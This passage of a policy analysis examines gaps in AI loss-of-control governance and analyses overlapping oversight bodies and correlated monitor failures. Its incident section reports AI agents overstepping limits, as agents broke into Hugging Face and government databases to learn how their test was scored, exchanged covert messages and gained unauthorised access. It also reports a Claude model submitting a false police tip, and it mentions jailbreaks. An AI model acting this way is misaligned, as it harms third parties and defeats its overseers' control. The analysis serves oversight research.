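Alignment and control, the category closest to loss of control, ranked first. The policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 2.3 in this category, against 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. The researcher's explanation is that people write rules about what they can already do. AI companies test their models anyway, so they can easily promise to test them, but nobody yet has the institutions to deal with large job losses from AI.

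Company policies raise the category's average, but without those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind it would still rank first, falling from 1.04 to about 0.91. They have a larger effect on security and conflict, where the average would drop from 0.73 to about 0.49 without the policies from those two companies and OpenAI.

This result weakens the worry that catastrophic risks fall between mandates. The people who write rules for AI have given loss of control a good deal of attention. If the main problem were that nobody had thought of catastrophic risks, alignment and control should be near the bottom of the table, but economic risks are there, even though every government has a ministry for the economy.

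The policies that score highest on control of advanced AI are ones that companies wrote for themselves, can revise, and apply only to their own models. No voluntary framework scored 3 on any risk. A minister who looked only at the averages might conclude that control of advanced AI needs legislation less than any other problem.

Eleven of the 29 subcategories had near-zero coverage across all 21 instruments, including protocols for escalating a problem with an autonomous system, crisis coordination, and monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' goals while pursuing others. Escalation and crisis coordination come late in the oversight chain. The policies that score well mainly cover testing and safeguards, which come earlier.

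After finishing, the researcher noticed that the list of risks also had a gap, because AI agents acting on their own in the world did not fit cleanly into any of its 29 subcategories. Such agents broke into Hugging Face that same year.

### Documents and capabilities

A similar analysis, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), found little coverage of loss of control in 684 U.S. federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. Only 38 mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, and only ten of those described measures against it in any detail. The risk tied for 17th out of 24 by number of mentions. Security weaknesses in AI systems ranked first, with mentions in 332 documents. Nine documents mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting, and one of them went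 into detail.

The two results are compatible because the samples differ. The matrix covers prominent instruments, including company policies, that its author chose partly for their relevance to frontier AI. Hung and colleagues included nearly everything the federal government proposes or adopts specifically on AI, and much of that deals with subjects to which loss of control isn't relevant. Some relevant rules may also be classified under other headings, such as dangerous capabilities, which 123 documents mentioned.

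Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the survey in which Saeri and colleagues had asked experts how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk, from 1 to 5. They converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents

Experts gave finance the highest rating for fraud, which converts to 1. Finance is mentioned in 20% of the documents on fraud, so its divergence is about 0.8. Nearly every sector shows a positive divergence because the ratings are high and no sector can appear in every document. Hung and colleagues say the scores can only rank sectors, not measure the size of a gap. Finance had the widest divergence even though it is heavily regulated, and their database mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI.

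Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed what governments can do as well as what they have written. For each of 24 countries, they looked for evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions and used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. A country in the top two tiers has "relatively stable arrangements". The table matches some of these indicators to steps in the oversight chain.

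| Step | Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Assess | Safety research and risk modelling | 11 of 24 |
| Notify | Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Notify | Sharing information and holding exercises across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Decide and act | Controlling deployment, including suspending or withdrawing a system | 5 of 24 |
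| Act | Emergency response and recovery | About 40% |
| Answer for the result | Clear boundaries of responsibility | About a quarter |

Countries do best at the start of the chain, as the company policies in the matrix do. Even there, the figure may overstate their ability, because the detection questions cover whether a government has assigned monitoring duties, published risk reports or issued warnings. A country could do well on all of these without being able to spot a copy of a model on a rented server.

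Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh set a higher bar for controlling deployment. A country reaches either of the top two tiers only if it has arrangements for suspending or withdrawing an AI system and its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. This measures practice better than counting documents does, but the practice may have little to do with catastrophic risk, because a data protection authority's ban on a chatbot would qualify.

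They also linked their indicators to types of risk. For catastrophic risks they selected research, testing, deployment controls, independent verification and cross-border information sharing, but they listed incident reporting and emergency response under other risks. They call the list a selection, but a reader who relied on it could overlook two of the weakest parts of the response to an escaped model.

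### What the scores leave out

A treaty can have strong text but very few staff to implement it. When Rhodes and Kemp drew their map, the organisation overseeing the Chemical Weapons Convention had around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has a comparably broad ban, had a support unit of three people and no system for verifying compliance. A grid that scored only the texts would rate the two treaties much the same. The EU's AI Office would score no higher in such a grid if its small evaluation unit had ten times the staff.

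A grid can also hide whether instruments are legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* compares jurisdictions across four areas of governance. The EU, Japan and Kenya have instruments in all four, but the EU's are binding, while Japan and Kenya have no hard law on general-purpose AI. The study shows this difference by recording the strongest type of instrument in each cell, which other gap analyses could easily do too.

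Anthropic's policy earned 2.3 out of 3 on alignment and control in the matrix, or 77% of the maximum. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on how they manage risk internally, such as through risk officers, audits and board oversight. Anthropic came first there too, but with 49%, and the median was 20%. None of the 12 had a central function coordinating all its work on AI risk. The matrix mostly measured what a policy contains, but the later steps of carrying it out depend on the internal arrangements that scored poorly in the 2025 paper.

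Scorers can also disagree about the same text. The researcher behind the matrix gave preamble text a score of at most 1, and the AI Act mentions control problems in its preamble. Someone who also counted the Code of Practice might have scored the Act higher. The scores rest on one person's judgement, although the excerpts and reasons behind them are public. Hung and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 684 documents. A related project had chosen it after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents. Using one model helps keep the scoring consistent, but six documents is a small sample to check it against.

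Some empty cells in a gap analysis mark harmless gaps. A human rights treaty does not need a section on biological weapons if another treaty has one, and a country with no AI developers may not need to license them. Other cells are empty only because the researchers found nothing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that a "No" in their assessment means they found no public evidence, which is a limitation for emergency plans because governments often keep those secret. For a similar reason, Rhodes and Kemp could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings with one another.

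### What a better analysis would record

Most grids have one row for each risk. For loss of control, a row for each step of the oversight chain would be more useful, because a single score for the whole risk can hide a step that nobody takes. The entries would be facts that a second researcher could check. The table shows a possible row for one step.

| What to record | Notifying the EU that a model has copied itself out of its developer's systems |
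|---|---|
| Who has the task | The developer, which reports to the Commission's AI Office |
| Trigger and deadline | The copying itself, within five days, for signatories of the Code of Practice |
| Legal force | The AI Act binds all providers of the most capable models; signing the Code is voluntary |
| Reach | Models on the EU market; no duty to warn India or Brazil |
| Resources | 36 people in the evaluation unit when enforcement began |
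| Use so far | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in |
| Who steps in if it fails | No other body with a duty to do so |

An analysis could also record why a step fails. A single number could not summarise the reason well, but the reason shows where a remedy would have to start. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, separates cases in which a rule does not cover the problem from cases in which the authorities lack information or the power to impose consequences. Collecting more incident reports would help authorities that lack information but not those that lack power.

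Past incidents can test only part of a gap analysis. *GPS-Bench* sorts governance failures into seven types, only three of which appear in the AI incident database it examined. The other four, which include rivalry between states and the leakage of dangerous capabilities, mostly arise before a product reaches the public. An analysis that weighted risks by recorded incidents would therefore neglect many of the catastrophic ones.

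Exercises can supply some of the missing evidence. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational simulation called Polaris II to see how information and staff would move between countries during a major outbreak. A similar exercise simulating an AI model's escape would show within a day or two whether anyone in Washington or Brussels knew whom to call in Brasília.

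## Who responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a real incident tested how companies and governments respond when AI agents get out of control. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was automatically scored. The break-in injured nobody, and the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so it was much milder than a model copying itself onto servers in three countries would be. Somebody still had to detect it, investigate it, warn others, stop the agents and answer for the result, and nobody had settled in advance who would do most of this.

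Other cases came to light over the following months. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September Australia's government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its health databases. In October Anthropic said that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

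The table lists the main responses to the Hugging Face break-in and how many days each came after 11 July, when the agents first got into the company's production systems.

| Date | Days | Response | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 2 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | Control of its own systems |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without naming a culprit | Its own decision |
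| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | Its own decision |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI tells the public | Its own decision |
| 29 July | 18 | Outside investigators start work at OpenAI | OpenAI's invitation |
| 24 August | 44 | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI, and the EU's AI Office sends formal questions | State law; the AI Act |
| 21 September | 72 | The UN scientific panel publishes a brief | Its mandate to advise |
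| 16 November | 128 | California sues OpenAI | State law |

### Detection

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the cut-off to 13 July. OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led them to the agents only on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In a longer technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that it had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

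OpenAI's staff made the connection within a day of starting to look. They found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed signs of trouble for weeks. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel not meant for messages, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a security test whose agents were also leaving each other messages, but advised that the test could continue. After discovering on 5 July that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service,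 staff took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the security tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of that response did not know about the messages.

Thompson's observation about governments applies here on a small scale, because the people who knew about the problem could not act on it. An outside agency might not have helped at this stage, since OpenAI's managers could have reported only what they knew themselves.

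### Warnings

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it connected them to the breach, and told the public a day later. A deadline like the five days in the EU's Code of Practice would not have produced an earlier warning, because the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agents were doing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that someone had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed.

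Among the bodies that deal with AI internationally, only the EU's AI Office was responsible for receiving a report of the break-in, and OpenAI sent it one. KQED found that California's SB 53 did not require a report, and that no law required AI developers to tell the public about such failures. Nobody was responsible for passing the warning on to governments outside the EU.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read files and wrote others to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in New York on 23 September, 14 weeks later. He said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also told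 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by how slowly the company had disclosed it, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). The agent might also have affected three other government systems.

OpenAI may be to blame for only part of the delay, because *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) used emails and text messages to trace delays in Canberra too. But the Australian government had no right to an early warning. Its cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published an advisory about the Hugging Face break-in on 24 July, five weeks after an OpenAI agent entered a government system.

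In one of the cases that Anthropic reported in October, a Claude model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police treated it as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Hugging Face had engineers who could recognise an attack on their systems, but a police tip line or a statistics office is much more likely to depend on the AI company for a warning.

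### An investigation by invitation

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

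The investigators had no legal authority. OpenAI invited them and set the limits of their work. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions. This scope left out what had happened in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the incident, as Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) explains. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the arrangement.

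METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admits it worried that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought the terms of the investigation were far too restrictive. One refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators next time. This reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and a law to compel companies that refused to grant it. Another reader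 pointed out that OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate.

The findings embarrassed OpenAI, so the company evidently did not use its editing rights to hide everything unflattering. The narrow scope is a bigger problem, because the investigators could not examine what a regulator would probably want to know first: why the safeguards had failed and whether managers had handled the early alerts properly.

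State prosecutors have powers that METR lacks. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly demanding answers from OpenAI. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A company can contest a subpoena's questions in court, but it cannot choose them.

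### Stopping the agents

Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the security test from running. By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. The European Commission might have asked for proof that the shutdown was complete, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

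The companies also chose their own corrective measures. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new safeguard that detects a model's attempt to break out of a test, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. These steps may well be good, but the companies can reverse them.

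### Holding OpenAI to account

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that OpenAI endangered people by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

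Bonta called the break-in only one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company has a point, since METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI if Bonta's claims about its safeguards are true. The case could also produce answers to questions that METR could not ask, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents.

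The public nuisance claim rests on a general legal doctrine much older than AI. California also has some leverage over OpenAI because Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta probably has no such agreement with most other developers.

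Criminal law may be less useful. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing on purpose would probably have violated the main US law against hacking. Its people could expect an indictment or sanctions. But that law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this.

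These proceedings offer Australia little. A court in San Francisco could order OpenAI to improve its safeguards, which would help people everywhere, but California is suing on behalf of its own public. Albanese could complain to Altman and raise the matter at the UN, but no AI body existed where his government could bring a claim.

### What the UN bodies did

The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the risks of misaligned agents, on 21 September. According to UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with the models. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It warned that safeguards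 designed today might not work once agents understand and can plan around them.

The brief also reviews how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity deal with failures, through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that these practices might not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence responded in ten weeks, which is quick for a body that mainly writes annual reports, but by then the event was over. Its evidence was also limited. Its figures for the number of agents and messages match METR's, so it apparently relied on METR's investigation, whose scope OpenAI had set. The panel (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", and it cannot demand documents from a company or warn a particular government that it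 is in danger. Its work will feed into the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, ten months after the break-in.

Other responses were political. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke at a Security Council briefing on 23 September, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

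### Would this have worked in a worse case?

Supporters of decentralised governance can find much to like in this response. Companies, non-profits, state prosecutors, the EU and the UN panel each did what they could, and they used one another's work. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own security tests and published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The UN panel apparently used METR's figures, and Bonta cited OpenAI's own reports in his lawsuit. Polycentric governance depends on this kind of mutual adjustment. Because there were several investigators, OpenAI also could not end the matter by satisfying one of them.

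A single agency might not have done any better in July, because it would have learned about the attack from Hugging Face or OpenAI, and neither company understood what was happening until the 20th.

However, most of the institutions responded after the danger had passed. OpenAI had shut down the main model about a month before Alabama and the AI Office sent their demands on 24 August. Only Hugging Face and OpenAI had stopped anything, and circumstances helped them. Greenblatt notes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the test's automatic scoring. METR found that many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face's cut-off, for reasons it could not explain. OpenAI still controlled the computers running the models and was willing to switch the models off once it understood the problem.

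A model that had copied itself onto rented servers abroad would have removed the last of these advantages, and the countries hosting the copies would have needed a warning. The Australian case is the closest test of such a warning. The incident was mild and the government friendly, but the public learned of it only after 14 weeks. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of gaps in warning other countries and in stopping a system that its developer no longer controls than of gaps in investigation, where several institutions stepped in, though late and with limited access.

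Companies that discover similar incidents in the future may also decide that it is safer not to disclose them. At the time of the break-in, KQED could name only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Both have since faced questions from the EU, and OpenAI faces a lawsuit that uses its own disclosures against it.

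## When overlapping bodies protect against gaps

Hugging Face noticed an attack that OpenAI had missed, and California's lawsuit may lead to answers to questions that METR had agreed not to ask. Such overlap is useful because any one body can fail. The arguments for and against it are much older than AI.

### The case for redundancy

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that an airliner is reliable because it has more parts than it strictly needs, and he thought the same applied to government. The article opens with a flight on which his pilot landed safely by using other controls to compensate for a rudder problem. An organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, he wrote in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus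 may be the height of folly* (2021). He considered early streamlining especially foolish, because managers then act as if they knew what works when they don't. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment favour a regime complex for AI but list redundancy among its drawbacks, along with gaps.

Elinor Ostrom's case for polycentric governance drew partly on research about American police. In the 1970s she and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments generally served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones. Crime laboratories were an exception because they are expensive and one can serve a whole region. In a 2010 article on global environmental change, Ostrom argued that governments at many levels should act on the climate without waiting for a global treaty, since they could learn from one another's attempts. She also recognised that polycentric systems suffer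 from free-riding and conflicting policies. Testing a frontier model seems closer to laboratory work than to patrolling a neighbourhood, so few governments may ever be able to do it well.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute data when a connection fails. If one of many overlapping forums stalled, the others would likewise keep working. Some forums would duplicate others, but they see this as a set of natural experiments in which some efforts succeed and others fail. Overlapping bodies can also combine. In 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a separate group with many of the same members, pooled their work on AI.

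The comparison with the internet only partly holds. Data can take another path because every connection carries the same kind of traffic and routers redirect it automatically. AI governance bodies are much less interchangeable. If the EU's AI Office ignored a company's report, the OECD could not fine the company instead, and nothing would automatically pass the report to a government that could act on it. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the internet, that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

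### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose each of five bodies has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous AI system. If their mistakes are independent, so that one body's failure doesn't make the others' more likely, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. To do as well alone, a single body would need a chance of missing it about 120 times lower than 30%.

Safeguards rarely fail independently, though. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason, such as a flood that ruins both a pump and its backup. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model:

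miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Here n is the number of bodies, p is each one's chance of missing the danger, and β is the share of those misses that have a common cause that affects every body. The first term is the chance that all of them fail from the common cause, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately. If β is 0.2, all five bodies miss the danger with probability 0.06 + 0.24^5, or about 6.1%, which is 25 times the figure for independent bodies.

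The table shows the chance that every body misses the danger when each one alone misses it 30% of the time.

| Number of bodies | Independent | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 9.6% | 11.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.7% | 6.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 15% |

Adding bodies soon stops helping, because the chance of a miss cannot fall below βp. Making the bodies less alike can help more. Three bodies with a β of 0.05 miss the danger less often than any number of bodies with a β of 0.2.

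Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Their more exact formula also gives about 6.1% in this example. They point out that even reviewers with nothing in common tend to miss the same difficult cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

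Nobody has measured β for the bodies that deal with AI, so 0.2 is only an illustration. Engineers often use 0.1 or less for hardware. β is probably higher for AI bodies because they have so much in common.

### What AI bodies have in common

Many overlapping bodies rely on the same tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) explains that a safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures how thoroughly a tester searches a list of harms that developers fixed in advance. Everyone who uses the list will miss a harm that isn't on it. Gaikwad found that English benchmarks missed harmful answers that a current model gave to prompts in other languages.

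Faults in a shared test can mislead everyone in the same way. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, EU and Australian teams measured the hacking skills of two AI models. For one of the two benchmarks, all the teams used software from CAISI, the American testing centre. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the teams may have underestimated the models' skills. The teams had deliberately made their set-ups consistent, and a fourth team with the same set-up would probably have made the same mistake.

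Testers also depend on a few companies for access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but the episode showed that one government can stop another's testers from seeing a model. A company that concealed a problem could also mislead every outside body at once.

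Funding is probably a bigger concern for non-profit evaluators, many of which rely on the same few donors, than for government institutes, each of which is funded by its own government.

Using AI models to judge other models is another shared weakness. Human reviewers cannot read everything an AI agent does, so testers increasingly leave some of the judging to AI models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which using different providers did not guarantee independent errors.

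Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent opinions a panel of n judges is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If it is 0.5, even a large panel is worth no more than two independent judges. In one cited study, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44.

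Human reviewers can supply some of the missing independence. In the exercise Seah and colleagues describe, Singapore's reviewers checked two AI judges' verdicts on agents working in Hindi and disagreed with one judge on about a quarter of the tasks and with the other on about half. The AI judges were generally more lenient than the reviewers, so a panel of similar models would probably have passed many of the same unsafe agents.

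### Whether a second tester finds what the first missed

Government testers have found serious problems that developers had missed. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Under certain conditions, an attacker could remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

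CyberScoop reports that work with American and British government researchers uncovered a new universal jailbreak (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules) for Anthropic's Claude. The flaw was so serious that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. Companies' defences have improved since the earliest tests, but by December 2025 the British institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Its staff needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes in previous tests.

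This is good evidence for having at least one competent tester outside the company, but weaker evidence for having two governments do the same job. The American and British teams examined different parts of OpenAI's safeguards, so their results do not show how often one institute catches something that another has missed.

In a joint test in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same set of primary-school mathematics problems. Singapore at first measured 89.9% accuracy, well below the other two, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams compared their code and traced the difference to how they had read the model's answers and limited their length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, against 96.4% for the United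 States and 94.8% for Britain.

Without the comparison, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its first figure. But the teams found a measurement error rather than a danger, and the test covered primary-school mathematics, which has little to do with loss of control.

Teams from different countries can also notice different things, including risks that a team working only in English would miss. In the later exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, one model seemed to protect sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team investigated and concluded that this was because the model was worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

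The institutes could measure how much a second tester adds by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which would put the total at about 20. Together, the teams have found 16. If they share blind spots, the true total is higher, because the estimate leaves out flaws that neither team can detect.

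This works only if the teams don't compare notes until they have finished. The international network of institutes has mostly done the opposite, aiming to develop common methods. Common methods make results easier to compare and mistakes like Singapore's easier to find. They also make it more likely that everyone will overlook the same danger, so the network should probably keep some of its tests separate.

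### When extra safeguards make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure in three ways. An added safeguard can itself cause a failure that disables the others, for example if a new guard is working for terrorists. Guards may also put in less effort if they expect their colleagues to do the job, and people who feel safer may take more risks.

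Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells one of Sagan's examples. The United States relied on a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders might not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or its communications had failed, so the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby to check. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a nuclear attack.

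AI testing has had a similar problem. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond their task during one of its hacking tests and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Every new body that runs such tests is another place from which an agent could escape.

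Shirking has to be severe to cancel out the benefit of having several bodies. If one diligent body misses 30% of dangers, five independent bodies would each have to miss about 79% to do as badly together, because 0.79^5 is about 0.3. But effort could fall that far. In the volunteer's dilemma, when the burden of acting is 30% of the benefit, each of five actors does nothing 74% of the time.

The effect also depends heavily on how shirking grows with the number of guards, as Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), a reply to Sagan. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard would be 75% effective and that each additional guard would lower everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried reductions of 15% or 5% of the previous value. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

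| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15% each | Bunn: minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought his versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. He also described how greater numbers can help. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight. A site with enough staff can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. Similarly, a small regulator might hesitate to confront a large AI company alone but be bolder if others were investigating too.

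In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards could make security worse when some of them were traitors. Shirking mainly wasted effort and made the traitor problem worse. Overconfidence did not make adding guards backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common failure. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. Bunn recommended collecting data from exercises with mock attackers.

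*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economics paper, identifies when shirking outweighs the benefit of numbers. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple case. Each of n bodies chooses its own probability of missing a danger, x, and would gain b if somebody caught it. A body's extra care matters only if all the others miss the danger, which has a probability of x^(n−1). The body therefore takes more care until the expected gain from a little more equals its cost, m:

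b × x^(n−1) = m

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by b gives the chance that everyone misses:

x^n = x × m / b

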